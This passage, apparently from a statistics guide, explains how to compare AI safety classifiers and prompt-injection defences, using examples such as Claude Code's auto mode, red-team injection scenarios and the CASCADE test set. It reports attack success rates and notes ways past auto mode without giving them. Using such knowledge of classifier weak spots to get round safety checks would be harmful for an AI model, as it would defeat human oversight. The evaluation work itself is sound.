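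Wang also found that, with 21 pairs, coverage can fall as low as 83.8% for Tango's interval and 91.5% for Bonett and Price's, depending on the true rates. He then widened both until their coverage could never fall below 95%. For the 21 children, the widened Tango interval still excluded zero, while the widened Bonett and Price interval ran from −1.2 to 50.0 points. A continuity correction has a similar effect. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to an R function that calculates several of these intervals, gives a corrected Tango interval of −3.1 to 56.1 points for the same data. When the conclusion depends on the choice of interval or correction, there is too little data to settle the matter.

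For most comparisons of safety classifiers, Bonett and Price's interval is the practical choice because it fits in one spreadsheet cell and performs well with few discordant pairs. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals are equally reasonable for anyone with suitable software, and Tango's has the advantage of matching the ordinary McNemar test. If a contract or release rule requires coverage of at least 95%, an exact method like Wang's is safer. Whichever method the analyst uses, publishing all four cells of the table lets readers apply another. OCBE-UiO's *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* documents an R function for the Bonett and Price interval and gives the result for the 21 children, which is useful for checking a spreadsheet.

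These formulas assume that the cases are independent, so they need adjusting when a test set contains many variants of the same attack. They also assume that each classifier's threshold was fixed before the test. Developers sometimes set thresholds using the test data, for example so that each classifier flags exactly 1% of the test cases. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2021), in *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery*, studied the same situation in drug research, where competing programs each select a fixed share of chemicals for laboratory testing. In their simulations, McNemar's test kept its false alarm rate near 5% but detected real differences less often than a method that accounted for the threshold's dependence on the test data. Adding Bonett and Price's extra counts greatly improved the intervals' coverage when the programs selected few chemicals.

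"Matched pairs" can also mean two similar but different cases, such as two coding sessions on the same kind of task, where a coin toss decides which session gets the new classifier. The operator then never sees how the new classifier would have handled the other session. *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) gives an interval for that design that relies only on the coin toss. This interval isn't necessary when both classifiers judge every case.

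### A paired bootstrap for F1 and precision

Some measures don't fit the paired table. Precision is one, because its denominator is the cases a classifier blocked, and two classifiers block different cases. The harmful share of responses shown has the same problem. So does F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × harmful cases blocked ÷ (2 × harmful cases blocked + benign cases blocked + harmful cases missed)

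A paired bootstrap can give an interval for the difference in any of these. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it:

1. Put each case in one row with its true label and both classifiers' verdicts.
2. Draw *n* rows at random, returning each row before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both classifiers' F1 on the drawn rows, and subtract one from the other.
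4. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

Each row has to be drawn whole, so that both classifiers' results on a request stay together. Drawing separate samples for the two classifiers loses the pairing, and in the 1,000-request example would give an interval close to the unpaired one, 1.1 to 8.9. If the test set was designed with fixed numbers of harmful and benign cases, it is better to draw from each group separately and keep those numbers the same.

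The bootstrap can't create kinds of cases that the test set lacks. If the classifiers never disagreed on the test set, every draw would give a difference of zero.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers gives enough counts to fill in the whole table. The testers blocked 143 dangerous commands, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937. The classifier allowed 6 of the commands the testers blocked, so both blocked 137.

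| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The difference in recall is (800 − 6)/1,053, or 75.4 points. The standard error is √(806 − 794²/1,053) ÷ 1,053, or 1.37 points, so the Wald interval is 72.7 to 78.1. Bonett and Price's method moves both ends down by 0.1 points. McNemar's statistic is 782. Pairing hardly changes the interval, because the correlation between the testers' verdicts and auto mode's is only 0.09. Treating them as separate samples would give 72.6 to 78.2.

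The table also shows what each might add to the other in an any-block pipeline:

| Order | Commands reaching the second stage | Caught by the second stage | Conditional recall | Stand-alone recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, then a person | 116 | 6 | 5.2% | 13.6% |
| A person, then auto mode | 910 | 800 | 87.9% | 89.0% |

At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, or 5.2%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 2% to 11%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The commands that got past auto mode were apparently harder for people too. In either order, the two stages together catch 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 points more than auto mode alone.

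These calculations assume that people would make the same decisions in a real pipeline. They might review prompts more carefully if auto mode left them far fewer, since the testers blocked more early in a session than after 50 prompts. But they might be less careful if they trusted auto mode to have caught anything serious.

The narrow interval covers only chance variation, and the study has other limits:

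- Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so it measures recall and not false positives.
- The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. People might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual.
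- The commands were clearly dangerous. The gap could be larger or smaller for commands whose danger depends on context, such as whether the user had agreed to a deletion.
- Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, auto mode's 1,053 verdicts would include many near-copies and the interval would be too narrow.

None of these is likely to explain a 75-point gap on commands like these. They are better reasons to be cautious about how large the gap would be in everyday work.

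### Usefulness with input and response filters

Hu and colleagues compared input filtering with response filtering and published the discordant counts for Usefulness, which means that the user sees a harmless, relevant response. On their own test set, 498 requests had a useful outcome only with response filtering and 25 only with input filtering. On the public ToxicChat prompts, the counts were 529 and 63. They calculated their intervals with a paired bootstrap of 10,000 draws, so their results are a good check on the simple formula.

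| | Own test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests | 1,250 | 5,654 |
| Useful only with response filtering | 498 | 529 |
| Useful only with input filtering | 25 | 63 |
| Difference (points) | 37.84 | 8.24 |
| Wald interval | 34.93 to 40.75 | 7.43 to 9.06 |
| Published bootstrap interval | 34.96 to 40.80 | 7.43 to 9.09 |
| Interval ignoring the pairing | 34.46 to 41.22 | 7.07 to 9.41 |

The formula and the bootstrap agree to within 0.05 points. Hu and colleagues also used the exact McNemar test, but with counts this lopsided, every version of the test gives a p-value far below 0.001. On ToxicChat, a study that gave each configuration its own prompts would need about twice as many prompts per configuration to match the paired interval's width.

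In the 25 requests in the smaller group, the filter flagged a useful response but not the prompt that led to it. Adding a response filter to the input filter blocks exactly these 25, so useful outcomes fall from 598 with input filtering alone to 573 with both.

### Apollo's test of two classifier versions

A publication may describe a paired comparison without giving counts, as Anthropic does for Apollo's second test of the auto mode classifier. On new attacks, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. These percentages have different denominators, so their difference is meaningless.

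To compare them, we need the old version's miss rate. Anthropic gives 12% for all of Apollo's attacks, including those it had used to improve the classifier. If the rate was the same on the new attacks, then out of every 100:

- the old version missed 12, and the new version catches half of these, a gain of 6.0;
- the old version caught 88, and the new version loses 2% of these, a loss of about 1.8.

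The discordant shares are therefore about 6.0% and 1.8%, and recall rises by about 4.2 points. The new version loses nearly one attack for every three it gains, a less impressive ratio than a reader might expect from "half" and "2%". If it had lost 7% of the old catches, recall would not have improved.

This calculation gives a new miss rate of 7.8%, while Anthropic reports 7%. Rounding could explain the gap, since "about half" might mean 55%. The reported 7% also includes the attacks that Anthropic had worked on, where the improvement was probably larger.

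Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate an interval, but can see how it would depend on that number:

| Number of new attacks | Wald interval for the gain in recall (points) |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | −1.2 to 9.6 |
| 400 | 1.5 to 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 to 5.9 |

With fewer than about 160 attacks, the interval would include zero. Publishing the two discordant counts and the total would have made these assumptions unnecessary.

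## Rare harms, repeated cases and claims of no difference

A paired interval can be computed from any four counts, but for some counts it is misleading. The data often contain a warning sign, such as a zero in one of the discordant cells or ten rows that all come from the same attack.

### When one system blocks everything the other blocks

Two configurations are nested when one blocks everything the other blocks, and possibly more. In the study by Hu and colleagues, filtering both inputs and responses is nested with filtering only responses. On their own test set, 498 of the 1,250 requests had a useful outcome with the response filter alone but not with both filters, and none had a useful outcome with both filters but not with the response filter alone. On ToxicChat, the counts were 529 and 0.

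The zeros would appear in any test set, because an extra filter that can only block can't create a useful response. The difference is therefore a single proportion, the share of requests whose useful response the extra filter removes. Here it is 498/1,250, or 39.8%, with a Wilson interval of 37.2% to 42.6%. The published bootstrap interval is almost the same.

The choice of interval matters more when the count is small. If the extra filter had removed only one useful response, Bonett and Price's paired interval would run from −0.2 to 0.4 points, although a negative loss is impossible. The Wilson interval would run from 0.01 to 0.45 points.

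Testing whether the difference is zero is of little use here. McNemar's test checks whether discordant cases are equally likely to fall in either cell, but here one cell can't receive any. Six losses and no gains give an exact p-value of 0.03, whether the test set has 100 requests or a million. A single lost response already proves that the difference isn't zero. An operator needs to know how large the loss is and what the extra filter achieves in return. The filter also removed 18 of the 30 harmful responses, a reduction of 1.4 points (0.9 to 2.3).

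### Equal counts and equal safety

Hu and colleagues' system that rewrites flagged responses showed the same 30 harmful responses as the system that blocks flagged ones. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.0, but the team warns that this doesn't show the two systems are equally safe.

These configurations are nested too, because rewriting affects only responses that the other system would block. It can therefore add harmful responses but never remove any. It added none in 1,250 requests. If the true rate of added harm were *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Rewriting could therefore add up to 0.24 points to a harm rate of 2.40%. On the 5,654 ToxicChat prompts, the limit is about 0.05 points.

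Whether 0.24 points is acceptable depends on a margin, the largest difference that the operator is willing to ignore. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two kinds of claim that use one:

- **Equivalence:** the whole interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.
- **Non-inferiority:** the interval excludes the possibility that the new system is worse by more than the margin. The new system may be better by any amount.

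The guide uses 95% intervals. The usual equivalence test, TOST (two one-sided tests), uses a 90% interval because each of its two tests is run at the 5% level.

Yang's Opus and Haiku judges each caught 501 of 560 harmful actions. The 90% interval for the difference in their recall is −2.3 to 2.3 percentage points, so they would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but fail one with a margin of 2. Passing would not make them interchangeable, because they disagree on 60 actions.

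The operator has to set the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates afterwards the smallest margin each result would pass, and treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. For one replication with a sample of 33, that limit was more than five times the estimated effect, so the paper recommends calling the result inconclusive.

A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to ignore. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how the software around a language model changes the model's results on safety benchmarks, and treated differences within a margin of 2 percentage points as negligible. One type of software, ReAct, made a statistically significant difference overall (p = 0.017) that was within this margin. But a 2-point margin would be far too wide for rare harms. A system's rate of harmful responses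 could quadruple from 0.5% to 2%, and the change would still fall within the margin in a large enough test.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases depends on how often the two systems disagree:

Cases needed = *k* × discordant share ÷ (difference or margin)²

The multiplier *k* depends on the goal. The table uses 80% power (an 80% chance of reaching the goal) and assumes 2% of pairs are discordant. The last two rows also assume that the systems' true rates are equal.

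| Goal | *k* | Cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detect a true difference of 0.5 points | (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 | about 6,300 |
| Show non-inferiority with a margin of 0.5 points | (1.64 + 0.84)² = 6.18 | about 4,900 |
| Show equivalence within 0.5 points | (1.64 + 1.28)² = 8.56 | about 6,900 |

For a comparison of recall, all of these cases must be harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, getting 6,300 harmful requests requires collecting 6.3 million requests. Halving the margin quadruples every figure. If the new system is actually 0.2 points worse, only 0.3 points of the margin remain, and showing non-inferiority takes about 13,700 cases.

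*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this approach to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, but the correct number is about 3,800. The calculation uses the multiplier for non-inferiority, which gives only 60% power for equivalence because the interval has to stay within both margins.

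Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of them stated a margin in advance. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different questions right.

### Seventy-two scenarios, ten attempts each

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

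If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If every attempt at a scenario always had the same result, the test would provide only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4%. Running three models on the same scenarios raises the number of attempts to 2,160 but adds no new scenarios.

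The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians call a group of related cases a cluster, and measure how similar its members are with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. With *m* cases per cluster, the effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

Effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 720 attempts are worth about 379. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting this number into an exact interval, which needs a real count of independent trials. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own success rate. It gives these limits for zero successes:

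| Correlation between attempts at the same scenario | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 4.1% |

No attack in the test succeeded, so the test can't show whether successes cluster, and therefore which row applies. The cautious limit is 4%. Testing more scenarios would lower that limit, but making more attempts at the same ones would not. The limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026) describes a researcher's later report of an attack that gets past auto mode about 80% of the time.

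The test is also weak evidence that auto mode itself prevents attacks. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would be 2 of 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. A drop from two successes to none could easily be due to chance.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%). These successes could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. The 95% interval is about 4% to 8% if attempts are independent, and roughly 2% to 14% if only scenarios are independent. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would show which interval is closer.

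Repeated attempts can also leave a rate's numerator and denominator in different units. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses but not the share of responses that were harmful.

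### Wrapped copies in the CASCADE test set

Clusters are harder to notice when each row contains different text. In the CASCADE test set, 3,281 of the 5,000 texts (65.6%) are other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as an imitation tool call. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced nearly all of these to their originals elsewhere in the set. After grouping each original with its duplicates and wrapped copies, they found at most 1,286 independent units.

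They then calculated intervals by resampling whole groups. The effective sizes below are rough estimates based on how much wider those intervals are. Referrals to a person count as flags.

| | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval from whole groups | Texts | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule engine, recall | 59.4–62.7% | 58.1–64.0% | 3,479 | about 1,000 |
| Rule engine, false positive rate | 5.0–7.4% | 4.0–8.2% | 1,521 | about 500 |
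| Pipeline, recall | 94.0–95.5% | 93.7–95.7% | 3,479 | about 1,900 |
| Pipeline, false positive rate | 10.2–13.4% | 9.6–13.9% | 1,521 | about 900 |

The same texts count as twice as many independent cases for the pipeline as for the rule engine, because a test set's effective size depends on how consistently each classifier treats related texts.

These wrappers also reveal whether a text is malicious, which is a larger problem that wider intervals don't correct. Four of the five appear only on malicious texts and contain attack phrases of their own, and the fifth appears only on benign texts. A rule that checks only whether a text begins with one of the four malicious wrappers catches 72.8% of malicious texts with no false positives, while the real rule engine catches 61.1%.

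The wrappers make the pipeline look more accurate. When each text is compared with its own wrapped copy, wrapping lowered the share of benign texts that the pipeline flagged from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised the share of malicious texts it flagged from 86.0% to 98.0%. On distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline's recall is 85.8% and its false positive rate is 21.1%, compared with 94.8% and 11.7% on the full set. When variants are built from templates, using the same templates for harmful and benign cases helps avoid this bias.

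### The cluster bootstrap

Clustering can change the conclusion of a paired comparison. Suppose the 1,000 requests in the invented example come from 100 attack templates with ten variants each, and each classifier gives the same verdict on all ten variants of a template. The 150 and 100 discordant requests then come from 15 and 10 templates. The difference is still 5 points, but its interval is −4.8 to 14.8 instead of 1.9 to 8.1.

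Real variants are rarely this uniform, and a cluster bootstrap accounts for how much they overlap in the data. It works like the paired bootstrap in the previous section, but draws whole clusters, such as scenarios or original texts, instead of single rows. Each resample includes all the rows of every cluster drawn and has as many clusters as the test set.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) applies this method to 15 tasks with five attempts each, and finds that intervals based on single attempts are typically narrower by a factor of about 1.5. The Python library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole clusters.

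A variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples the rows within each cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the more conservative of the two.

Both versions need enough clusters and some events. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as a usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering, and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level can give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 clusters and few harmful responses. Its bootstrap was unreliable for harm, so the researchers relied on another test. With no events, as in Anthropic's 720 attempts, every bootstrap draw gives zero, so the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an artificial cluster with one success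 and one failure, which gives the interval some width.

The sample size for a paired test depends on how strongly the differences between the two classifiers are correlated within clusters, not on how strongly each classifier's verdicts are. Even a tiny correlation matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 860 per subject. For one pair of closely ranked models, a correlation of 0.0002 raised the number of questions needed by 19%, to about 40,700.

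### Twelve safe clips in a fairness audit

A large test set can contain very few cases for the rate being measured. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audits a rebuilt version of a published system that flags harmful TikTok videos. It tests 790 clips and compares false positive rates by language, but only the 200 safe clips count towards those rates.

| Language | All clips | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
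|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not detected | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

The largest gap, 8 points, is between English clips and those whose language the software couldn't detect. It is based on 58 safe clips, only 12 of them in the undetected group. One fewer mistake in that group would lower its rate to 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. The p-value for the gap is 0.59.

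This result doesn't show that the system treats the groups equally. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that a test of this size had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed. For an 80% chance, it would need about 270 safe clips in each group. An auditor who can't collect that many should publish the counts and say how large a gap the test could have detected.

The audit found stronger evidence earlier in the pipeline, where all 790 clips could be used. The system cuts off each clip's speech and on-screen text at a fixed number of word pieces. Vietnamese needs more pieces for the same amount of text, so the typical Vietnamese clip keeps 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip. The difference is only narrowly significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042), and the audit didn't test whether it changes any decisions.

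An escalation pipeline further reduces the number of cases at the second stage. At Claude Code's published rates, the first stage would send about 85 of 1,000 benign actions from one group of users to the second stage, which would block about four. Comparing the second-stage rates of two such groups would depend on about four blocks in each.

### Many comparisons from one test

Ten classifiers make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, an analyst who tested every pair at the 5% level would still expect about two significant differences. Young corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0011 here. The invented comparison of A and B has a p-value of 0.0016, so it would be significant if it were the only test, but not if it were one of 45.

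Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/45, the second with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, which suits a search for candidates to test again.

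The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst looked at. Subasi and Chudziak reported the largest gap for each type of error but corrected for all six pairs they tested. *evalci* also applies its corrections to all pairs, so an analyst can't weaken them by reporting only a few.

### Test data that the developers have already used

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for choices based on the sample. CASCADE's developers chose its thresholds using texts from the set they tested it on, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say this makes the overall results too optimistic by an unknown amount.

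CASCADE also compares each input with a list of reference texts, and 73% of the distinct texts on that list appear word for word in the test set. Among malicious texts without wrappers, recall was 92.4% on those on the list and 83.2% on the rest.

Developers who set thresholds on one part of the data and test on another should keep each cluster within one part, because otherwise a text could be in one part and its wrapped copy in the other.

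Public benchmarks carry a similar risk, since developers may have trained their guards on them. The most accurate guard in Young's study, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for the study. WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, so it did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts. Young notes that the new prompts may favour the kinds of attack he expected to succeed. They may also be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that any guard was trained on the public ones.

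### Wrong labels

When harm is rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort an estimate of recall. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers correctly label those 10 but also mislabel 0.5% of the benign requests as harmful. About 60 requests are then labeled harmful, of which about 50 are benign. A classifier that catches 9 of the 10 harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones would appear to have a recall of about 16%.

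Random label errors also make two classifiers look more alike. If 5% of labels are wrong regardless of what the classifiers decide, a true difference of 5 points in accuracy shrinks to 4.5. Label errors that resemble one classifier's mistakes are worse, because they favour that classifier. Such errors could occur if a language model related to that classifier supplied the labels.

Relabelling the discordant cases is an efficient check on an accuracy comparison, because only those cases affect the difference. The reviewers shouldn't know which classifier gave which verdict. For recall, they also need to check the cases labelled harmful, since wrong labels there change the denominator. Even a small check can find labelling errors. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight texts labelled benign that the CASCADE pipeline had flagged and the separate rule engine had not. One was a request for software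 to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the pipeline had correctly flagged a mislabelled text.

A check on an automatic grader has to include cases where it could make the errors that matter. People found all 117 of Hu and colleagues' rewritten responses safe, so the agreement between people and the grader doesn't measure how often it would miss a harmful response.

### Changes between test dates

Two systems tested in different months may get different results because something else changed in between. Anthropic's comparison with Codex used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results in August. Hu and colleagues recorded several commercial models only by names that a provider can later reassign to a different version, so repeating the study might produce different responses.

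The scoring can also change. Singh altered only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. To separate scoring changes from real changes in performance, evaluators can save the raw outputs and rescore both systems with the same rule. If they compare a new classifier with last year's results, they should also rerun the old classifier on the new date.

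A system can even change during a single test. CASCADE adjusts its thresholds as requests arrive, and its main blocking rule produced denials only among the first 48 of the 5,000 texts. CASCADE denied twelve malicious texts early in the test, but when identical copies appeared later, it referred them to a person instead of denying them. Shuffling the texts would have changed which cases were affected without removing the effect. Evaluators can instead let such a system finish its warm-up on separate traffic, or reset it before each run and report the warm-up results separately.
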